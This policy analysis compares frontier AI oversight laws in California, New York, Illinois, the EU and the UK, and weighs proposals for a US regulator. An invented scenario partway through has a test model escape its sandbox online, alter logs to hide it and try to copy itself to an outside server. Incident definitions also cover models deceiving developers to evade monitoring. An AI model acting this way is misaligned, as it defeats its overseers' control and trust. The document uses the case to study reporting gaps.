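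The table starts with the diagnosis. A harm that fits more than one row needs more than one remedy. The times are mostly counted from a government's decision to act, so they leave out years of warnings. Each comes from a single case, and an emergency or a hostile Congress could easily change it.

| Diagnosis | Smallest remedy likely to be enough | Time in a past case |
|---|---|---|
| The law does not reach the harm, but the agency understands it | Add the harm to the agency's mandate | Tobacco: nine years from the FDA's defeat in court to a new statute |
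| The agency lacks knowledge that another agency has | Consultation or borrowed staff | NASA's study of Toyota's electronics: ten months, with no new law |
| The agency could act but gives the harm low priority | A deadline and a visible measure; then advice it must follow or rebut | Mortgage repayment rule: 30 months from statute to final rule. Dam licences: measurable change within ten years |
| Several agencies could act, and each waits for the others | Name a lead agency | The 1986 biotechnology framework, which named lead agencies for shared reviews: 18 months from proposal to final version |
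| The agency's powers start too late | A new before-the-fact power for an existing agency | New drugs: five years from the first bill, but about eight months from the 1937 deaths |
| Another agency has a better-suited goal and staff | Transfer the task | Supervision of companies that owned thrifts: one year from the 2010 law |
| The agency's goals conflict, pressure has failed and no other agency fits | A single-purpose body with its own powers and money | NRC: three months from law to opening. TSA: one year to take over screening. CFPB: one year to open, and three and a half until its main mortgage rule took effect |

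## Where legislatures have placed frontier AI duties so far

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have added frontier AI to the work of existing agencies. Their laws share much of the same wording and so impose similar duties, but the required reports go to different kinds of office. In California they go to the office that handles wildfires and earthquakes, in New York to the bank and insurance regulator, and in Illinois to both the emergency agency and the attorney general.

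### What the three laws have in common

All three laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, regardless of how capable models below that threshold are. The heaviest duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

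A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control.

These laws avoid several weaknesses of securities and consumer law because they protect third parties and don't require a sale. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, even if no investor or customer relied on them. A fall in share prices does not count towards the bill's $1 billion property damage threshold. A company can still weaken its commitments by rewriting its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

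Developers must also report a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define as any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

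| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Host's older job | Coordinating disaster response | Supervising banks and insurers | Preparing for disasters and attacks |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
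| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one occurred |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Dedicated office | None in the Act | Yes | None in the Act |
| Developers pay the running costs | No | Yes | Yes |
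| First public summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these fines, and only large developers have to pay them. If a developer with $400 million in revenue concealed an incident, it would break all three laws but would not face these fines.

### California's emergency office

Legislators said they wanted reports under SB 53 so that the government could "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" to emerging threats. The bill does not explain why they chose the Office of Emergency Services to receive them, but an emergency office is a natural choice if the aim is a quick response. The office already takes reports of chemical spills and has contacts across the state's police, fire and health services.

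Companies must report a dangerous spill immediately, while an AI developer normally has 15 days to report an incident. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but that authority could be the police instead of the emergency office.

The office also has little power. It reviews incident reports and can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The Act does not let the office inspect a laboratory, demand a model for testing or order a repair, and provides no specialists to interpret the reports. On the four-question check, California has improved the flow of information but done much less about the other three questions.

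An early dispute arose in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. Enforcement depends heavily on how a company words its framework, because the attorney general would have to prove that the company broke rules it wrote for itself.

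The emergency office's first anonymised summary of incidents is due from 1 January 2027. A summary listing no incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that developers were careful, that they failed to report incidents, or that their incidents did not meet the definition.

### New York's financial regulator

New York's original choice of agencies was closer to California's. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version legislators passed in 2025 sent incident reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency division. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted the law closer to California's, but the amendments she agreed with legislators and signed on 27 March 2026 moved the reports to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services.

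State officials presented this as building on the department's existing work, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. Banks and insurers already have to report serious cybersecurity incidents to it within 72 hours. Its staff are therefore used to receiving urgent technical reports from reluctant companies, which seems more relevant than their knowledge of insurance.

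The department may also have useful infrastructure. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential AI reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

The new office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives it a general power to write rules, which California's emergency office lacks. For example, it can consider requiring more information after an incident. Large developers must register and share the office's costs, so DIGIT does not compete with bank supervision for money. The office does not judge whether a model is safe, so registration is not a licence. If a developer fails to register, DIGIT can fine it $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is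 less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to be covered.

DIGIT is still tiny. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported in September that Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, would be its deputy director. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the law, for which she was still hiring, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

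DIGIT's head answers to the superintendent of financial services, whose reputation depends mainly on banks and insurers. Dedicated funding reduces the risk that the superintendent will neglect DIGIT but does not remove it. This autumn, a top New York regulator warned financial firms about the dangers of powerful new models and told them to consider updating their own risk assessments (Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*).

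The amendments also narrowed what developers must report. The 2025 version covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request. The final law uses California's narrower definition. New York therefore has a better-equipped regulator for these duties, but it will probably receive fewer reports.

### Illinois's emergency agency and its auditors

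Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the Illinois Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Legislators created the host agency to prepare for atomic explosions, sabotage, fires, floods, earthquakes and other disasters with "natural or technological causes" (reproduced in LegiScan, *Bill Amendment*). The agency also regulates radioactive materials, so it has some experience of supervising companies as well as responding to disasters.

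The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026) would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, while its *SB3312* named the emergency agency. SB 315 sends them to both. The Act contains no statement of reasons, but an advantage is that the attorney general, who can sue, learns of an incident without waiting for another office to pass on the report.

Illinois is also the first state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor that has employed or contracted experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. These conditions are much firmer than the White House accord's promise to hire an auditor.

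The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe, so a developer that carefully follows a weak framework could get a good report. The auditor can see unredacted material, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer redact the report before giving it to the state, so officials may know less about the developer than the auditor it pays.

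Neither the New York nor the Illinois law is in force yet, so there is no evidence of how well the agencies given these duties perform. A court might also block the laws before that evidence exists. Trump's December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the White House argues that a patchwork of state rules would hold back American AI.

### One incident in three states

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a large developer is testing an unreleased model on programming tasks. The model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and is supposed to have no internet connection. It finds a flaw in the test software and gets online. Staff notice within an hour and disconnect it. The model has visited a few websites and hurt nobody.

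The developer does not have to file an incident report in any of the three states, because nobody has died or been injured, no catastrophe has occurred, and the model has not deceived anyone. The event might appear in the developer's next summary of internal risks, normally due every three months, but only if the developer has treated it as part of an assessment of catastrophic risk.

EU law has the same gap. Schwab and colleagues describe a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act, which found that neither law requires developers to report near misses or provides a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and an escape from a test environment seems worth reporting for the same reason.

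Now suppose that on Friday 5 March an engineer discovers that the model altered its logs to hide the connection and tried to copy itself to an outside server. The test was not designed to provoke deception. If this behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the incident meets the fourth definition and the deadlines start.

| State | Who is told | Deadline | What the office can do next |
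|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Saturday 20 March | Review the report and pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies |
| New York | DIGIT | Monday 8 March | Review the report, pass it to other agencies, and write rules requiring more information after future incidents |
| Illinois | The emergency agency and the attorney general | Monday 8 March | Review the report and pass it to the same kinds of recipient as in California |

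The table assumes that the engineer recognises the problem immediately. But the developer's lawyers might spend a week discussing whether the risk is "materially" higher, and an office can't correct them if it hasn't heard about the problem. An employee might report the incident instead. California and Illinois protect staff who manage these risks against retaliation if they warn the attorney general about a serious danger, and New York's attorney general runs a portal for whistleblowers in technology companies.

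After receiving a report, none of the three offices can use these laws to order the developer to stop the test, hand over the model or repair the flaw. The attorney general could sue if the developer reported late or broke its own framework, for instance by skipping a containment check it had promised. All three states also exempt the reports from public records laws. This protects security details, but the owner of the outside server may never learn what happened unless the developer or an official explains it.

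### The European Union's AI Office

The EU assigned supervision of general-purpose models to a new body, the AI Office, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up in 2024. The AI Act gave the Commission sole responsibility for supervising the companies that build these models. The Act's preamble justifies this by the need to concentrate expertise at EU level. Otherwise, 27 national authorities would each have needed people able to examine a frontier model.

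The duties for developers took effect in August 2025, and the powers to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, the Commission can restrict a model or take it off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million in California.

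The office is also more likely to learn of a model early. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that level or of learning that it will.

In the invented incident, the model's brief visit to a few websites would probably not be a "serious incident" under the Act, a term that covers harms such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The model's attempt to copy itself is less clear-cut. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights. The AI Office can also ask questions or run tests without waiting for an incident,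 which is its main practical advantage over the American hosts. However, the Act mostly does not cover a model that a company never offers in Europe.

A purpose-built body can still have mixed missions. By 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them worked to promote European AI research and the use of AI in industry. A similar combination of promotion and regulation led Congress to split the Atomic Energy Commission, though the European office has few large domestic developers to protect. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that AI agents blur the line between the office's responsibilities and those of national authorities, which could delay a response, and that governments are struggling to pay for the technical expertise that supervision requires.

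The office has had enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge it. The Commission opened a case against X under its social media law in December 2023 and did not impose a fine until December 2025. Models already on the European market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. Political pressure may matter more than legal powers. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

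### The United Kingdom's existing regulators

The British government took the opposite approach in a 2023 policy paper. It set out five principles for AI, including safety and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields. The government reasoned that these regulators knew how people were using AI in their sectors and that a new law might soon be out of date. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it depends on developers' cooperation and cannot order them to change anything.

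Ofcom began work in 2003 as the regulator of broadcasting and telecommunications. Parliament greatly expanded its role with the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful material. Ministers had preferred Ofcom to a new body because it had relevant experience and an established organisation.

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images, which appeared publicly on the site. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. X announced restrictions on the feature within days. Ofcom could move quickly because X lets users share content with each other, so it clearly falls under the Online Safety Act. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater,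 and in serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to block a service.

Ofcom had much less authority over images made in the separate Grok app, even though the same model could make the same images there. The Act covers services where users share content, search engines, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside all of these if it interacts with only one user at a time, does not search multiple websites and cannot produce pornography. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate whether the standalone Grok service had created illegal images. It could only consider whether the company had proper age checks for pornographic material.

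The case is decent evidence for both sides of the argument about existing regulators. An agency with staff, legal powers and existing contact with the company responded faster than a new body could have. But its legal basis for acting was the sharing of images, and the harm started with a model that could make them.

Parliament had already made it a crime in 2025 to create intimate images of an adult without consent, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until February 2026, after the scandal. The offence applies to the person who creates the image and does not give Ofcom authority over the developer.

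The same month, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to close the chatbot gap. The government did so by amending the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament. The resulting Act lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to illegal AI-generated content through regulations, without another full statute. Parliament moved much faster than Congress, which took nine years to act on tobacco. But the power covers illegal content, so it would not require a developer to tell Ofcom that a model had escaped from a test.

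## Comparing the proposals for a United States frontier AI regulator

Parliament could extend Ofcom's powers because Ofcom already regulated part of the problem. No US federal agency has a comparable starting point for frontier AI. People who want a regulator also disagree about whether a government agency should do the job. Their proposals range from giving each existing agency a share of the work to leaving most of it to private auditors.

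### Dividing the work among existing agencies

Kupor's proposal is the least detailed. He suggests that the Super Intelligence Force may end up dividing AI regulation among federal agencies. The idea fits his view that fixed rules would soon be obsolete, and the administration could start on it immediately, without waiting for Congress.

Dividing existing powers among agencies would work reasonably well for a car crash or an attack on a bank, because agencies with suitable goals and staff already handle those. But it would not create new powers, so if no agency can order a developer to stop using a dangerous model internally, assigning that task to one of them would not help.

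Google proposes that a new industry-based organisation govern frontier models while existing laws cover less capable systems in wide use, a plan Frazier and Walker (2026) discuss in an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*. This would leave sector agencies to handle the harms they understand best.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published the best-known plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. He argues that AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities is probably only a few years away, and that developers are building it faster than they are learning to understand it. He wants the United States to create a Standards Body, which could be a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would pay most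 of the cost, so that the body could afford top engineers and enough computing power to test large models.

The process would go as follows:

1. The body sets scores on a group of benchmarks. A model that reaches them counts as frontier, and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. The lab voluntarily shares each new frontier model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous hacking and biological capabilities, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
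4. Once the tests prove reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States, even if it is foreign or open.
5. After release, the lab works with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities.

Hassabis expects the body to update its tests about once a quarter at first. Labs would help design the early tests, but the body would eventually write ones the labs had not seen, so labs couldn't tune a model to pass them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough, though that would probably need an antitrust exemption.

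Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's proposal and that Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful. Amodei wanted a stronger regulator, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares to the Federal Aviation Administration because it would be a federal agency able to block releases from its first day. Hassabis hoped the body he proposed would be running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), but by early December the administration had not set one up.

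The plan has a large gap. Review begins only when a company wants to release a model, so a developer that keeps one for its own staff would not have to submit it. The benchmarks might also exempt dangerous models from review. If the body raises the scores that define a frontier model as the technology improves, a model that counted as frontier in 2026 could be exempt in 2028 even though it is just as good at hacking.

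*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company instead of the model. Regulation might apply once a company's yearly spending on AI research reaches a set level. The paper points out that a rule based on training computation would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's small o1-mini, even though it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A trigger tied to the company would also cover models still in training.

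### The version developed with Bessent

Bessent helped develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing in July. According to Claims Journal, the new regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street firms and AI companies would both play a larger part in setting safety standards. It was unclear what tests the regulator would use, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. Two months later, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis wrote in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that the body in the Treasury's plan would report to a Treasury official, so the choice of supervisor may have changed.

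Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would build the supervisor around the Commerce Department's testing centre rather than the SEC. He accepts that the SEC has unmatched experience of overseeing self-regulatory organisations, but it lacks the expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. The centre seems the better choice, though it would have to grow a good deal first.

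### How FINRA works

A firm that trades securities for the public generally has to join FINRA. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) lists FINRA's main jobs, including writing and enforcing rules, watching for market manipulation, licensing professionals and resolving disputes. Members' fees pay for the work. When FINRA wants a new rule, it sends a draft to the SEC, which asks for public comments and decides whether to approve it. FINRA's examiners inspect firms, and its own hearing panels decide disciplinary cases. A firm that loses can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

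The SEC used to have much less control. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said that the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hope never to use it. In 1938 the Maloney Act extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD).

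*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) recounts how gaps in self-regulation led Congress to strengthen the SEC in 1975. More of the private bodies' rules then needed federal approval, more of their disciplinary decisions were subject to federal review, and the SEC gained more power to change their rules or write its own. The private bodies still did most of the daily work, but the government increasingly determined how they did it.

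Even then the NASD could be lenient with its members. In the early 1990s many dealers on its Nasdaq market avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at customers' expense. Two economists drew attention to the pattern in 1994. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police its market, and the NASD agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years and give outsiders at least half the seats on its board. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. Thomas reports that FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.

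The episode shows that a supervised private body can improve after a failure. But the economists found the problem in price data that outsiders could obtain. If a private AI body approved a dangerous model, its supervisor might discover the mistake only by running its own tests.

FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it usually doesn't depend on the goodwill of any one of them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent at that scale than a new system of private assessors.

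### Alpine Securities and the power to block a release

In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, had misused customers' money and charged them unreasonable fees. The panel ordered the firm's expulsion and, while Alpine appealed, told it to stop the misconduct. FINRA later accused Alpine of disobeying and began a faster procedure that could have expelled the firm before the SEC reviewed the case.

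Alpine sued, relying partly on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not hand government power to a private body that no official controls. Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024) reports that the appeals judges unanimously barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before SEC review, but split two to one over FINRA's wider authority. Notice & Comment, a law blog, explains that the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because an expelled firm must close its securities business immediately, and the SEC cannot undo that by ruling in the firm's favour later.

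The court's preliminary ruling assessed Alpine's chances of winning and, as National Law Review stresses, left the final merits for later. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Carlton Fields' *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement* concludes that FINRA keeps its structure but must allow SEC review before an expulsion takes effect.

A lab whose model failed Hassabis's compulsory review would be in a position similar to Alpine's, though somewhat milder because it could still sell its older models. But models age quickly, and winning an appeal after six months might be worth very little if a rival had released a better model two months after the review. A court could well require a federal official to confirm the private body's decision before it took effect.

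Congress would then have to decide whether the developer may release the model during the official's review. If it may, a dangerous system could reach the public before the review is over. If it must wait, the private body has in effect blocked the release on its own authority, much as FINRA tried to do with Alpine. A quick decision by the official would solve most of the problem. But the official would need to understand the test results well enough to disagree with them, so the government would need much of the expertise that the private body was supposed to provide.

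Changes to the tests could be slow too. Once the SEC publishes a proposed FINRA rule, it normally has 45 days to decide and can extend this to as many as 240, although some minor rules take effect immediately. If an AI body updated its tests every 90 days and each update took 240 days to approve, its approved tests would always be more than two updates behind. Congress could reduce the delay by requiring approval for broad standards but not for changes to individual tests.

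The Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) gives that arrangement some support. The justices allowed a private company to help calculate telephone companies' payments into a subsidy fund because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final say. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a private body that blocks a release.

### Frazier's separate evaluators

To avoid giving one private organisation so much power, Frazier suggests that Congress charter several evaluation bodies, each supervised by the agency that already has expertise in the relevant risk. A body for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Commerce Department's testing centre would decide which models are covered and set minimum standards for the evaluations.

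The private bodies would do research, write standards, test models and audit labs. A federal agency could force a company to hand over information, punish it or suspend a model. A private body could do these things only if its decisions took effect after a prompt independent review. Congress would set deadlines for these reviews in advance. It could also decide whether a developer may release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

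This deals well with the problem in *Alpine*, but less well with a model that deceives its developer or escapes from a test, because no existing agency obviously understands that risk. The Commerce centre could supervise an evaluator for it, but the centre would need new powers. The supervising agencies would also be adding AI to their older work, so some might give their evaluators little attention.

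Frazier hopes that competition between evaluators will improve their methods, but he warns that developers may look for the most lenient one. Suppose three evaluators each pass a dangerous model 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that can try all three and choose which result to use has a 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, chance of getting the model through, compared with 20% if it must use only one.

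The simplest answer is to stop developers from choosing their verifiers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the government eventually assign one accredited verifier to each kind of risk. Government examiners would do the main assessment themselves.

### Sunstein's commission and the president's power to dismiss it

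In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes a new federal regulator in sixteen notes that he calls preliminary and tentative. He favours a commission of perhaps five members that could investigate companies, require regular reports, write rules and impose fines. It would also have explicit authority to issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He has not decided whether the commission should license developers or be funded by them.

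Sunstein would like the commission to be independent of the president but thinks Congress probably cannot make it so. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the president may dismiss members of the FTC without giving a reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court overruled a 1935 precedent and treated writing rules, deciding cases and suing companies as executive powers that the president must control. A commission like Sunstein's would have most of these powers.

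The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, because of its "distinct historical tradition". Putting an AI office inside the Federal Reserve probably wouldn't give the office the same protection. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau within the Federal Reserve, but the Court held in 2020 that the president could dismiss the bureau's director at will.

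Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause, though nobody could enforce the promise. The Congressional Research Service describes firmer options, in which Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority vote before the commission acts.

Suppose a five-member commission needs four votes for any decision, and three members belong to the president's party. The president's allies could not punish a disfavoured company without persuading at least one member from the other party. But if the president dismissed two members and nobody replaced them, the commission could not make any decisions. If developers needed its approval before a release, they could not release any new models. If they could release models unless the commission objected, it could not stop a dangerous one. Voting rules therefore protect companies from some abuses of power,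 but they do not protect the public from a president who wants no regulation.

Thomas sees the ruling as an argument for a private body, where only the board could remove board members. The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend makes a similar argument in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (2026), pointing to the sudden order against Fable and Mythos. Wilf-Townsend thinks auditors with long contracts could be a partial buffer against such decisions and could give the public an expert view when officials refuse to publish their evidence.

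That protection may shrink as a private body gains power. The president can still dismiss the officials who supervise it. Alpine also argued that FINRA's leaders exercise so much government power that the Constitution's rules for appointing officials apply to them, but the appeals court did not decide the question. If a court accepted that argument for an AI body with the power to block releases, the body's board might lose much of the independence that made such a body attractive.

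### Gadinis's standards and auditors

Gadinis concludes from *Slaughter* that any federal AI regulator other than the Federal Reserve would answer to the White House. He would start with the safety systems that companies already have. The big labs publish safety frameworks, describe their models' limits and failures in documents called system cards, and let some outsiders test models before release. He thinks these systems lack a written standard that every frontier lab must meet and independent auditors to check that each lab meets it.

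His model is accounting standard-setting. In 1973, professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards. It operated like a club until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001, the standard-setting board became separate from the industry that funded it, and its members gave up their ties to firms and worked full time. Regulators, including the SEC, gained a veto over board appointments in 2009. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards, and the United States has a similar board of its own.

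An independent standard could be useful soon. For example, once the Illinois audits begin in 2028, legislators could require auditors to check developers against a common standard as well as the developers' own frameworks.

Accounting standards have force because the law makes listed companies publish audited accounts. A legislature, a stock exchange or large customers would have to give an AI standard similar force. Auditors also need supervision. After Arthur Andersen approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect auditors. Ramanna and Shroff describe a later House proposal to abolish the board and move its work into the SEC. The proposal failed, but it shows that private standards don't remove politics entirely.

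### The proposals against the four checks

The table treats the Hassabis and Bessent plans separately because the second leaves so much open.

| Design | Reach | Priority | Capacity | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing agencies | Good for harms in a known sector; poor for internal models and escapes from tests | Usually low, because AI competes with older work | Each agency needs its own experts | Existing powers, many of which start after release |
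| Hassabis's standards body | Frontier models headed for release, including foreign and open ones | High | Strong if industry pays enough | Voluntary review at first; later, a model must pass before release |
| Bessent's version | Unclear | High in the new body, lower at its supervisor | No announced source of money | Unclear |
| Frazier's evaluators | Good for cyber and biological risks; no natural home for loss of control | High in the evaluators, mixed in the agencies | Specialised, but several bodies compete for the same experts | Agencies can compel and block; evaluators mainly test and advise |
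| Sunstein's commission | As broad as Congress makes it | High, unless the president opposes its work | Depends on budget and pay rules | Reports, rules, fines and emergency orders; licensing undecided |
| Gadinis's standards and auditors | Whatever the standard covers, possibly including internal use | High | Can pay market salaries | Depends on who requires the audits |

Sunstein's commission has the strongest powers, and the private designs would find it easier to hire. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, about four times the top of the federal scales. But these strengths depend less on the designs than the table suggests. Thomas accepts that Congress could, in theory, let a government agency collect fees from industry and pay above the normal limits. He prefers a private body because Congress has repeatedly given such advantages to self-regulatory organisations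 and does not give all of them to ordinary agencies.

### Objections to an industry-funded body

The most useful list of problems is in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations by the specialists Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom are former government AI officials. They see the problems as questions for the regulator's designers to settle at the start, not as reasons to delay.

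They compare industry funding to the credit rating system before the 2008 crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their securities. The small number of AI labs makes the danger worse. If a body employed 100 engineers at $1 million each and five labs shared the cost equally, one lab could threaten to withdraw the pay of 20 engineers.

Thomas would collect the money from companies that provide computing power, through a charge with upper and lower limits set in the statute. These companies would pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer would have much control over the budget. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* replies more generally that companies already influence AI policy through lobbying that the public cannot see, and that a formal body would give outsiders a role too. Nguyen and colleagues would separate the funding more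 sharply, letting industry pay for shared testing tools but using only money from neutral sources to pay for deciding what counts as safe.

Wilf-Townsend describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat which suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and monitored matters a lot. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors systematically under-reported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them more closely, the auditors' reports became more accurate and pollution fell. The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show whether any one of them would be enough. Pollution is also easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive people.

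Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary of the Treasury, has a broader objection. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, Steele (2026) accepts that self-regulatory organisations could be part of AI regulation but not all of it. He fears a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The SEC's experience of voluntary supervision at the investment banks partly supports this concern. Hassabis's plan exempts developers below the frontier, which should spare most small companies the cost, but large labs could still try to shape the tests that a growing competitor must pass. Thomas would reduce this risk by letting the federal supervisor decide who has to join.

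Secrecy is another difficulty, because a report on a model's skill at designing weapons might help someone build one. The body would also be a target for foreign spies, since it would have early access to models from every leading lab. Nguyen and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which results the public sees, which go only to the lab, and which the government classifies. A small group with security clearances would pass information about threats to the people designing tests, but would not write the tests. This seems workable, but outsiders would still have to trust many judgments they could not check.

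Labs currently decide for each release what evaluators may examine. The Council on Foreign Relations specialists propose agreements that combine several years of funding with access to models, including internal ones, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. Thomas would go further and require models for internal use to pass safety tests too. This would close the gap in Hassabis's plan, and a statute would be more dependable than an agreement a company could refuse to renew.

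Even with perfect access, the body would not cover some harms. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public will not trust a regulator that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They propose reserving seats for public interest groups and allied governments, and protecting funding for assessments of people's rights.

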